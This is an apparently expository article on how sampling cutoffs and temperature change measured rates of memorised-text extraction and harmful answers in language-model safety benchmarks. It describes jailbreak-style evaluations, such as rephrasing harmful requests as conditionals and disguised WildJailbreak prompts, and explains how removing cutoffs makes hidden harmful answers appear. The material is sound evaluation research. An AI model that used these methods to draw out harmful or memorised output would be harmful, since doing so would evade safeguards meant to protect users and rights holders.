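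A larger $k$ doesn't always extract more memorised text. When Hayes and colleagues allowed one attempt per passage on Pythia 2.8B, about 1.5% of passages had at least a 10% chance of extraction with $k = 2$, but fewer than 1.3% did with $k = 40$ or $k = 80$. With enough attempts, the larger values extracted more than $k = 2$. Raising $k$ makes it possible to extract more passages, but it also spreads the probability over more tokens, so the passages that were already possible become less likely. For the same reason, greedy decoding can overstate the risk from a user who tries only a few times. On Pythia 2.8B, top-40 sampling took more than 17 attempts per passage to have an even chance of extracting as many passages as greedy decoding, which extracted 1.3%.

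Hayes and colleagues describe the ceiling as the worst case for a given model and sampler. It is a poor estimate of how much the model has memorised, because it includes every passage with a positive probability, however small. Cooper and colleagues point out in the study of books that some of those passages may just be predictable. The ceiling also doesn't apply to someone who runs the same model without a cutoff.

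### Teacher forcing

Nobody has to draw thousands of responses to find these probabilities, because the researcher already knows the text. In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the known text through the model and reads the probability of each successive token, without sampling anything. The study of books explains the procedure with the phrase "the orange cat". If each word is one token and "the" is the prefix, it works like this:

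1. Feed in the whole phrase. In a single pass, the model computes scores for the next token at every position.
2. Take the scores that follow "the", apply the temperature and cutoff, and convert the scores to probabilities. Read the probability of "orange", even if another token is more probable.
3. Do the same with the scores that follow "the orange", and read the probability of "cat".
4. Add the logarithms of the two probabilities and take the exponential of the sum.

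If "orange" has a probability of 2% and "cat" has 60%, multiplying them gives 1.2%. The calculation uses logarithms because computers can add them more accurately than they can multiply many small numbers.

Hayes and colleagues fed in the text one token at a time. Cooper and colleagues realised that one pass over the whole text was enough, so teacher forcing takes less compute than generating a response with greedy decoding. Top-k sampling applies its cutoff after the model has computed the token probabilities, so a researcher can use the same pass to calculate a text's probability under greedy decoding, under top-40 sampling and in the full distribution.

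The structural zero arises in step 2. Cooper and colleagues state that the whole suffix has a probability of zero if any of its tokens ranks outside the top 40 at its position.

### The same text with and without the cutoff

Suppose there are three suffixes of 50 tokens each. In the first, every token has a probability of 98%. The second and third are the same, except that each has one token with a probability of 0.05%, which ranks 35th at its position in the second suffix and 60th in the third. Suppose also that wherever top-k sampling with k = 40 keeps the correct token, the 40 tokens it keeps have 99.9% of the probability in total.

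| Suffix | Full distribution | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens at 98% | 36.4% | 38.3% |
| One token at 0.05%, ranked 35th | 0.0186% | 0.0195% |
| One token at 0.05%, ranked 60th | 0.0186% | 0 |

Under the full distribution, the model produces each of the last two suffixes with probability $0.98^{49} \times 0.0005$, or about once in 5,400 responses. Top-40 sampling reduces the probability of the last suffix to zero and slightly raises that of the other. Without the cutoff, a user would have a 95% chance of extracting the last suffix within about 16,000 attempts.

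A suffix that contains a token top-40 sampling would discard also has a probability of at most 2.4%, because a suffix can't be more probable than its least probable token. If it contains two such tokens, the limit falls to $1/41^2$, or 0.06%.

Longer texts are more likely to contain an excluded token. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to score 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff. Under top-40 sampling, 41.1% of the 10-token suffixes had zero probability, compared with 89.6% of the 50-token suffixes. If every token had the same independent chance of exclusion, 41.1% would correspond to a chance of about 5% per token, and 93% of the 50-token suffixes would contain an excluded token. The actual share is a little lower, probably because some passages are more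 predictable than others.

### Why the researchers used top-k

In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues explain that they chose top-k sampling because greedy decoding is rare in practice and misses passages that a sampler would find. They set the temperature to 1 to keep the model's own probabilities. They expected to lose little by keeping only the top 40 tokens, because a long passage is likely to appear only if nearly all its tokens have high probabilities.

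Their threshold supports this. They counted a suffix as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires its 50 tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least about 87%. A suffix with two tokens outside the top 40 can't reach 0.1% even in the full distribution. A suffix with one such token could reach it only if the geometric mean of the other 49 was about 94% or more. Cooper and colleagues also preferred undercounting memorisation to overcounting it, and a cutoff that turns borderline cases into zeros fits that aim.

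Tests without the cutoff suggest it made little difference to their main question. Hayes and colleagues found broadly similar extraction rates with and without the top-40 cutoff on Wikipedia articles and computer code. In the OLMo study, Cooper and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with the full distribution, where every passage had a positive probability. They had counted a passage as memorised only if its probability exceeded that of nearly all comparable passages the model had never seen, a threshold well above the low probabilities that the cutoff had changed. As before, 50-token suffixes gave more evidence of memorisation than 10-token ones in all three sizes of OLMo 2 they tested.

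Text with a positive probability may still be impossible to extract in practice. The OLMo study also tested *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. To set a threshold for memorisation, Cooper and colleagues used a 2025 novel by the same author, which the model could not have memorised. No 50-token suffix from the newer novel had a probability above $10^{-21}$ under top-40 sampling. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could extract only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts per prefix. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

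Teacher forcing can distinguish a probability that small from a structural zero, which sampling can't do. It gives a number that researchers can compare between models or checkpoints even if the text never appears in a sample. A cutoff removes some of that advantage. Under top-40 scoring, a suffix with a probability of $10^{-20}$ counts as memorised, although it would never appear in practice. A suffix that would appear in about 1% of responses sampled from the full distribution could score zero because one of its tokens ranks 41st.

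### Near-identical wordings

An exact-match test misses a response that reproduces a copyrighted page with one comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

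Scoring every such continuation is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling would need about 100,000 responses per passage to reliably estimate a total probability of 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues used beam search instead. At each position, their search extends 20 partial texts with each of their top 40 tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last position, it keeps all of them, up to 800 complete continuations. They then added up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound because the search may miss some close matches, but the search takes only about as much computation as sampling 20 responses.

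For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, but near-identical wordings had a total probability of more than 85%. When Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, was tested on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell short of the 0.1% threshold as exact text but passed it once close matches were counted. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero. In one case, the model put a space after a dash where the book has none, and the passage had a total probability of 77.7%.

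The cutoff gives such an exact match a probability of zero, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap. Without the cutoff, an exact text with a token outside the top 40 would have a probability of at most 2.4%, still far below 77.7%. Most of the gap comes from counting a single wording when the model spreads its probability over several.

For OLMo 2 7B, nearly half of the Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable when close matches were included had an exact-match probability of zero. For OLMo 2 32B, including close matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Counting only exact matches would suggest much less memorisation, even though many of the close copies differ from the originals in ways a reader would hardly notice.

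The same problem is likely to be larger for behaviours that don't depend on exact wording. Two sets of dangerous instructions can mean the same thing but share almost no words, so a five-edit limit would miss most of the alternatives. If an evaluator scores one fixed harmful sentence and gets zero, the model may still give the same advice in other words under the same cutoff. Hayes and colleagues suggested using their method to estimate the risk of harmful outputs, but an evaluator would need to cover many possible wordings.

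A password or phone number is useless if one character is wrong, so only the exact text matters. A score of zero under top-40 sampling therefore correctly means that a user of that sampler will never get the secret from that prompt.

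## Words people write that the cutoff excludes

Ordinary writing, unlike a memorised passage, can be worded in many ways. A cutoff would matter less if it removed only tokens that no sensible writer would choose. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truncation Blind Spot* by counting how often, in text written by people, a cutoff would have stopped a language model from choosing the writer's next token.

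### The exclusion rate

For a text of $n$ tokens, the measure is

$$\text{exclusion rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_t \notin R_t]$$

where $x_t$ is the writer's token at position $t$ and $R_t$ is the retained set there. The bracket equals 1 if the token falls outside the set and 0 if it falls inside. The researchers used teacher forcing to find the rank and probability of each of the writer's tokens, so the extra cutoffs that some software adds by default when sampling cannot affect the result.

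Garcés Arias and colleagues used five open models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B. The 5,261 texts were fiction from BookCorpus, news reports from Wikinews and Wikipedia articles from WikiText.

| Cutoff | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 (greedy) | 49.5% | 47.8% | 51.3% | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
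| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

At an exclusion rate of 8% per token, top-k sampling with $k = 50$ could reproduce only about 1.5% of 50-token passages word for word if exclusions were independent. The true share is probably higher, because exclusions tend to fall close together.

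The models had probably seen much of the fiction and Wikipedia text in training, which would make the measured exclusion rates too low. One Wikinews report, from January 2026, is newer than all five models. With $k = 10$, the cutoff excluded 24.6% of its tokens for GPT2-XL and 14.8% for Qwen2-7B, compared with an average of 15.7% for news. A single report can't establish whether the rates are too low, but it shows that the cutoff also excludes tokens from text the models have never seen.

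### Where the exclusions fall

About three quarters of the tokens people write are among the model's five most likely. Between 4% and 7% rank outside the top 100.

The low ranks come mainly from positions where many continuations are acceptable. After "Her brother worked as a", hundreds of occupations fit. If 100 of them had a probability of 1% each, top-k sampling with $k = 10$ would exclude 90% of writers' choices, even if the model's probabilities exactly matched how often writers chose each occupation. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ would exclude 10%. Where one token has 99% of the probability, either rule excludes at most 1%.

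Garcés Arias and colleagues also sorted the excluded tokens by word type, using three smaller GPT-2 models and 600 passages. With $k = 10$, the cutoff removed 42.4% of tokens in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adverbs, but 12.0% in function words, such as "the" and "of". Raising $k$ to 50 reduced the rates to 24.4% and 2.7%. Writers can usually choose among several nouns or verbs, but grammar leaves them little choice about function words.

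*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models write before they answer a question. Many of the most frequent low-probability tokens were words like "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which had low probabilities because other words would have served equally well. Others, including "confuse" and "messed", signalled real doubt.

### Rules with a minimum probability

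Some cutoffs use a probability floor: they keep every token whose probability exceeds a minimum, however many there are. Hewitt proposed two. Epsilon-sampling uses a fixed floor, $\epsilon$. Eta-sampling lowers the floor where the model spreads its probability widely:

$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\, e^{-H}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of spread. When $N$ tokens are equally probable, $e^{H}$ equals $N$.

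In a separate analysis, Garcés Arias and colleagues compared these rules with the usual ones on the same texts. The top-p rates in that analysis were slightly higher than in the table above.

| Rule | Writers' tokens excluded | Average tokens kept | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 | 82% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 92% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 96% |
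| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 | 94% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 96% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 95% |

Epsilon-sampling with a floor of 0.0009 keeps about half as many tokens as top-p 0.9 and still excludes fewer of the writers' choices. This is because a rule that may keep an average of 90 tokens per position retains the most probability by keeping the most probable tokens wherever they occur, as a single fixed floor does. Top-p keeps many very improbable tokens at positions where many words could come next. Hewitt reports that with GPT-2 it allows more than ten thousand words after "The". Where the model is confident, top-p discards tokens with probabilities of several per cent.

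Garcés Arias and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of floors to keeping more tokens at open positions. Hewitt's measurements on GPT2-XL suggest otherwise, at least for epsilon-sampling, which cut most heavily at open positions, while top-p did so where the model was confident.

The confident positions matter most for rare behaviours, because a chatbot that nearly always refuses a request is confident about its first words. With a floor of 0.0003 at temperature 1, a token needs a probability of 0.03% to be eligible for sampling, compared with 10% under top-p 0.9. In the earlier example with eight checkpoints, this floor would have allowed the harmful answer from the first checkpoint, where its probability was 0.25%.

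Min-p sampling, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, can set a higher floor. The floor is a fraction of the leading token's probability, so it is highest when the model is most confident. With a fraction of 0.05, if a single refusal token holds the rest of the probability, a behaviour token needs about 4.8%, almost the same as under top-p 0.95. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not test min-p.

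### The case that the tail is error

Defenders of cutoffs can reply that the discarded probability was never meaningful, because the full distribution is a blurred version of the correct one and removing the tail undoes the blurring.

Hewitt expresses the idea as a mixture:

$$P = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\, Q$$

$P^*$ is the true distribution of the text the model learned from, $Q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is near 1. The $Q$ part is the hedge, which helps in training because the penalty for each token, $-\ln P$, grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. To show the damage, Hewitt mixed a uniform distribution into a much simpler model that counts five-word sequences. Its text was coherent until it drew a word from the uniform part. That word created a context the model had never seen, and the text after it was nonsense.

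Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a high enough floor removes every token whose true probability is zero. Suppose the model never gives any token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. All the tokens other than $i$ then have a total of at least $e^{-\delta}(1-P^*(i))$, which leaves token $i$ with at most

$$P(i) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}\,(1-P^*(i))$$

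If the true probability of token $i$ is zero, the model can't assign it a probability above $1-e^{-\delta}$. Any token with a model probability above that level could therefore really occur.

They also identified the softmax bottleneck as a source of the errors. A model computes tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot set each score independently. Some tokens may get too much probability because raising the scores of other tokens raises theirs too.

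The argument still applies to newer and larger models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, mostly without chat training. As the models wrote longer texts from the full distribution, the entropy at each step kept rising, although their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model eventually draws a rare token it knows little about, which disrupts the text that follows. Larger models did little better on Wikipedia articles and stories, but moderately better on code.

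### How much of the tail is noise

Hewitt's theory limits how probable a noise token can be. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.8, the example value in the paper, and the noise is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each gets at most

$$\frac{0.2}{50{,}000} = 0.0004\%$$

Top-p 0.95 can remove a token with a probability of almost 5%, more than 10,000 times as high. The theory therefore supports removing the extreme tail, but not dismissing a behaviour with a probability of 4.7%, or even 0.25%.

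Hewitt criticises top-p for excluding words that people write. At the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald", so with top-p 0.95 the model cannot write about any other Donald. Hewitt also thinks the words that top-p removes after "My name", such as "was", are unlikely to be noise. When a prompt repeated the phrase "The feeling!", top-p could only continue the repetition. When a prompt listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital. That is useful for answering questions, but an evaluator counting wrong answers would get zero because top-p had excluded them all.

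Finlayson and colleagues prove that tokens above the floor are genuine, but tokens below it may be genuine too, and they accept that any floor discards some genuine tokens. The guarantee also holds only if the model is very accurate. A floor of 5% requires that the model never understate any token's probability by more than 5% of its true value, and a floor of 0.03% reduces the permitted error to 0.03%. Because probability alone was too crude a test, Finlayson and colleagues went on to design a sampler that sometimes rejects a token and keeps a less probable one.

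On human text, the models gave the tail about the right total probability. Top-p 0.9 removed 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the writers' tokens, and top-k 10 removed 18% of the probability and 18.8% of the tokens. This also counts against treating the whole tail as noise, because writers would almost never choose tokens from it if it were all noise.

A correct total can still hide mistakes about individual tokens, and Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match doesn't rule out model error. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) could measure such mistakes because they used a GPT-2 model as an artificial language, which gave them the true probabilities. They trained other models on a million of its sentences and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones. The new models gave genuine sentences, especially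 rare ones, too little probability and scrambled sentences too much. More training data reduced the first error but did not remove it. These models were small, but the result suggests that a tail can contain both real possibilities and errors.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the Pythia models' probabilities with counts of what followed each context in their training data. The models' errors were large at open positions, where cutoffs exclude the most human choices. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the fit got worse as the real continuations became more varied. One line of computer code appeared 14,151 times, yet the largest model would have had to move 79% of its probability to match the counts. The softmax bottleneck could not explain most of the mismatch, because a distribution with the same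 kind of constraint could fit the data far better than the trained models did.

Calling the cut distribution the model's real one is also a problem, because $P^*$ describes the text a model learned from, whereas a safety evaluation measures what the model will produce. If a harmful answer begins with a token that would be an error in human writing, someone who samples without a cutoff can still receive the answer. The objection would succeed if such tokens usually led to nonsense, but the exclusion data come from English prose by human writers, mostly on harmless subjects, and can't show whether they do. For the same reason, an exclusion rate of 8% doesn't mean that a cutoff hides 8% of harmful behaviours.

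The results for human text may not apply to chatbots either. Cao and colleagues found that chat training reduced entropy, and that the largest models had too little of it afterwards. A chatbot may therefore have less excess probability in its tail than the models on which the original argument was based.

### Telling noise from a weak disposition

An evaluator can't tell from a token's low probability alone whether it is useful or irrelevant. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied models learning to solve mathematics problems. The improbable tokens included "wait" and "however", which often began a new line of reasoning, as well as irrelevant words like "cost" and "fine". The useful ones had higher probabilities on average, but that difference can't be used to classify any particular token.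 Training that protected improbable tokens above a min-p floor raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests to 60.17%, 2.66 percentage points higher than earlier methods, so some improbable tokens were evidently worth keeping.

What follows the token is better evidence. An evaluator can place the rare token at the start of the response, sample many continuations without a cutoff, and count how many show the behaviour. The token's contribution to the behaviour rate is

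$$P(\text{token}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{token})$$

A token with a probability of 1% adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a coherent harmful answer if such an answer follows it 90% of the time, but almost nothing if it nearly always leads to nonsense. Cao and colleagues use a related quantity, the expected entropy of all the text after a candidate token, which should be high when the token leads to nonsense. They prove that adjusting probabilities by this quantity could in theory stabilise long texts without the loss of variety that a cutoff causes. The full procedure is impractical, but estimating the entropy for one token takes only ordinary sampling.

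A capable model may continue almost any opening fluently, so an evaluator who judges a token by the coherence of its continuation should also try other tokens that had about the same probability. The evaluator can also compare the token's probability across prompts. Nearly uniform noise would give a token roughly the same tiny probability on every prompt, so a token at 0.5% on dangerous requests and 0.0004% on unrelated ones is unlikely to be noise of that kind.

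Checkpoints can add evidence, because a weak disposition that training is strengthening should gain probability over several of them, while comparison tokens that started at the same level stay roughly where they were. A rise between two checkpoints isn't enough evidence. Izzo found single checkpoints at which a model briefly put its probability on a meaningless token after short contexts, then recovered. The smallest models' probabilities also fluctuated much more than the largest model's. Repeating the training from a different random start would help, because a rise caused by chance is unlikely to recur for the same token.

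## Sampling settings used in published safety benchmarks

In the worked example, top-p 0.8 at temperature 0.7 hid a harmful answer at six of the eight checkpoints. Alibaba recommends the same values for its Qwen-2.5 models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them with any settings. Recent safety studies of open-weight models mostly either follow the developer's recommendations or set the temperature to 0. If the developer doesn't recommend any settings, a software default may determine which answers can appear.

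### Recommended settings

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, followed the recommendations. They tested whether the grammar of a harmful request affects a model's refusal, using 16 open-weight models from eight families. They rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other forms, such as a past-tense question or a conditional. For each version, they drew ten responses and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful.

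The study lists values for temperature, top-p or top-k for seven of the model families. Families without a recommendation ran at temperature 1 with top-k 50 and no top-p. Gemma-2 is the only family without an entry, so it presumably ran on those defaults.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended values for Qwen3, the successor to Qwen-2.5, as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same temperature and top-p, without top-k, to test the safety of six models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

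| Models | T | Top-p | Top-k | Entry threshold | Found in ten full-distribution draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 27.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3, Olmo-3, Tulu-3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | – | 21.1% | 90.7% |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | 14.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 14.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 11.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 (unset) | 0.95 | 64 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
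| No recommendation | 1 | 1 | 50 | none | – |

The thresholds come from the formula in the worked example, which assumes only two tokens, one for refusal and one for the behaviour. Under that assumption, a top-k of 20 or more removes nothing. In a real vocabulary, top-k 50 can remove a token with a probability of up to 1/51, or about 2%.

The last column gives the chance that ten draws from the full distribution would include a behaviour whose probability is exactly at the threshold. With the recommended settings, ten draws would never include it. For Qwen-2.5, the cutoff can therefore hide a behaviour that would almost certainly appear in ten draws from the full distribution.

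Counting the best of ten attempts also makes the cliff higher. Just above the threshold, the behaviour's probability after temperature is $1-p$, so the chance of at least one success in ten jumps from zero to

$$1 - p^{10}$$

This is 65% for top-p 0.9 and 89% for top-p 0.8. With a single attempt, the jumps would be 10% and 20%.

The thresholds make model families harder to compare. A harmful answer with a probability of 13% in every model can appear in samples from DeepSeek and Gemma-3 but not from the other families with a recommended top-p. In a side experiment, Klerings and colleagues report average refusal rates for the original harmful commands of 99% for Qwen-2.5 7B, 94% for Apertus 8B and 90% for Gemma-2 9B. Qwen-2.5, which refused most, had the highest threshold, and Gemma-2, which refused least, presumably had no top-p cutoff. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and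 they differ in many other ways, but a difference in settings alone could produce the same ranking.

Comparisons within one model are more reliable because the settings stay the same. In all 16 models, the share of requests that got harmful answers rose when the grammar changed, by 15 to 71 percentage points for the most vulnerable grammatical form. But the size of such a change can depend heavily on the cutoff. Suppose extra safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 25% to 20% on every prompt. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten draws then falls from 94% to 89% with the full distribution, but from 77% to zero at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9.

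Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1 8B model on instruction data in which all the safety examples were commands. None of the 100 harmful commands then succeeded in ten attempts, but 85% of the conditional versions did. When they varied the grammar of the safety examples, the success rate fell to 8% for conditionals and rose to 23% for commands. They suggest that commands succeeded more often because the second model saw fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while it was still trained to follow commands in the rest of the data.

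The paper lists temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for both Llama-3 and Tulu-3, the source of the training data. If the researchers also used those values here, the first model could have given a harmful answer a probability of up to 21% on every command and still produced none in 1,000 responses. The rise from 0 to 23% might then partly reflect prompts that were already close to that threshold. The fall from 85% to 8% could also overstate the change in the model, although many prompts would have to be near the threshold to explain much of the fall.

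### What happens when the evaluator sets nothing

Many developers of open-weight models publish their recommended sampling settings alongside the model in a file called `generation_config.json`. Some programs load this file automatically, so an evaluator can use a top-p or top-k cutoff without choosing one.

Hugging Face's *Generation* documents the defaults in version 5.0.0rc2 of the Transformers library, a pre-release from the winter of 2025–26. The library uses greedy decoding unless the user or the model's file turns sampling on. When sampling is on, the same file supplies any temperature, top-k or top-p value that the user hasn't set. If the file leaves them out, the library uses a temperature of 1.0, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 1.0, so a model whose file doesn't set these values still gets a top-k cutoff.

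vLLM has two sets of defaults. In version 0.18.0, from 2026, vLLM's built-in values are temperature 1, top-p 1 and top-k 0, which apply no cutoff. A researcher who creates the settings object in Python and leaves those fields alone samples from the full distribution. vLLM can also run as a server that answers requests from other programs, and there the model's file takes priority. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the documentation for version 0.8.4 from April 2025, warns that the file can override the default values.

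| Software | Cutoff if the evaluator sets none | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers 5.0.0rc2 | From the model's file, otherwise top-k 50 | `top_k=0` and `top_p=1.0` |
| vLLM 0.18.0, settings object in Python | None | Already off |
| vLLM 0.8.4, server | From the model's file, if there is one | `--generation-config vllm` at launch |
| SGLang, server | From the model's file | `--sampling-defaults openai` at launch |

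The defaults for SGLang, another program for running models at scale, come from its *Sampling Parameters*. The source code of OLMo-core, the library for the OLMo models, instead sets the default temperature to 0.

Setting the temperature to 1 does not remove a cutoff that came from the file. Suppose an evaluator wants to sample from the full distribution of a Qwen-2.5 model and sets only the temperature, to 1, in requests to a vLLM server. The server still applies the recommended top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, so the two-token threshold is 20%. At the fifth checkpoint in the worked example, the harmful answer had a probability of 11.9%, but this evaluator would measure its rate as zero.

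Upgrading the software can also add a cutoff. In version 0.7.2, from February 2025, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling* notes that the program ignores the model's file unless the user asks for it. By version 0.8.2, a month later, the server loaded the file by default. An evaluation that sent the same requests before and after the upgrade could show a drop in harmful answers even though neither the model nor the script had changed.

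One file from that period, for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images, set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1, which amounts to greedy decoding at any temperature. ywang96 (2025), a member of the vLLM project, traced a bug report to this file. An evaluator who used these settings to draw 1,000 responses to a prompt would have received the same response every time, apart from rounding differences.

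A published list of settings can also be ambiguous. Klerings and colleagues ran their models with vLLM, where leaving top-k unset means no limit, but the default of 50 they state is the one in Transformers. A dash for Llama-3's top-k could therefore mean either no limit or 50. The difference would rarely matter for the first word of a refusal, because top-p would usually discard tokens ranked below the top 50 anyway. It could matter more at positions where many words fit.

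Settings other than top-k and top-p are also worth checking. The Transformers library supports min-p, epsilon and eta cutoffs, and lists of banned tokens. vLLM's default maximum output length is 16 tokens, so an evaluator who left it unchanged would miss any behaviour that starts later in the response.

### Sweeps over temperature, top-p and top-k

Repeating a benchmark with different sampling settings shows more directly how much they matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for PreSafe, their method for training a reasoning model to decide, before it starts to reason, whether to refuse. A PreSafe model resembles the two-token example because its first few words largely determine whether it refuses or begins to work on the request.

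The main tests covered six PreSafe models and three attack methods. The success rate was exactly zero in 6 of the 18 combinations, at settings with a two-token threshold of 14.6%. Readers can't tell from the success rates alone which of those zeros are structural.

The sweep varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two of the trained models, based on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. The rate of harmful answers generally rose with all three. Temperature had the largest effect, especially on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Both models became much less safe on that set once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, but safety still got worse at very high values.

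Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The main WildJailbreak test used 250 prompts, and with one response to each, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The sweep also used a different judge model, and the two judges' results differed by about 10%, so the sweep's results are easier to compare with each other than with those of the main tests.

The larger effect of temperature doesn't mean that cutoffs are harmless. The two-token formula gives the following measured rates for three behaviours.

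| Full-distribution probability | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | T = 0.6, no cutoff | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 8% | 0 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 20% |

Removing top-p at temperature 0.6 makes the first two behaviours possible, but the low temperature keeps them rare, so a test with 250 prompts could easily miss the change. Raising the temperature to 1 increases the third behaviour's rate from 9.0% to 20%. It also lowers the threshold from 14.6% to 5%, so the behaviour with a probability of 8% becomes possible. If Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept top-p at 0.95 when they raised the temperature, some of the increase they saw could have come from tokens that passed the cutoff for the first time.

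Changing one setting at a time can miss the full rate of the behaviour at 3%, which appears only when the temperature is 1 and the cutoff is off. Gu and colleagues used this design in a sweep unrelated to safety. They asked Qwen3 models for random numbers and compared the results with the requested distribution. In separate runs, they varied the temperature from 0 to 2, switched off top-p and switched off top-k, each time keeping the other two settings at their recommended values, so no run used the full distribution. None of the settings they tried made the numbers acceptably random, and they concluded that changing the decoding settings could not solve the problem.

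When OLMo3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was asked for a random digit without being allowed to reason first, its full distribution gave 3 a probability of 69.4%, 7 a probability of 15.5% and 5 a probability of 8.3%. The choice would therefore have been far from uniform even with every cutoff removed.

Klerings and colleagues list temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 as the recommended settings for Olmo-3. Applied to the same figures, these settings would leave the trained model with only the digits 3 and 7. It would never produce 5, although it would choose 5 about once in 12 draws from the full distribution. In the base model, before chat and reasoning training, the ten digits had probabilities between 5.7% and 13.6%, and the same settings would keep eight of them.

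### The case for temperature 0

Some researchers avoid choosing a cutoff by using greedy decoding. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 879 prompts about harms in Bangladesh, written in English and several styles of Bengali. They set the temperature to 0 to separate the model's decision from "sampling noise", citing a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and others which found that changing only the decoding settings could greatly change how safe open models appeared.

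*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used temperature 0 wherever it could be set, to reduce sampling variance. The study turned harmful questions into multiple-choice questions with only harmful options and measured how often 14 models complied.

Testing at temperature 0 requires only one response per prompt, so Islam and colleagues needed 15,822 responses instead of the 158,220 that ten samples per prompt would have required. Another laboratory can also repeat the test without matching top-p or top-k, because neither setting can change which token ranks first. At temperature 0, vLLM switches off both cutoffs and rejects requests for more than one response to a prompt. Small rounding differences between machines can still change a response when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

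The drawback of greedy decoding is its entry threshold of 50%, which is higher than that of any recommended setting in the table. When Chen, Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 300 questions in Chinese without answer options, it gave no harmful answers. When they told it to choose an option and explain why, it gave harmful answers to 72.3% of the questions. The new format therefore changed the model's leading response to about 217 questions. But greedy decoding can't show whether harmful answers to the original questions had a probability of 0.01% or 40%. If it was 0.01%, the new format created nearly all the risk, but if it was 40%, much of the risk was already there.

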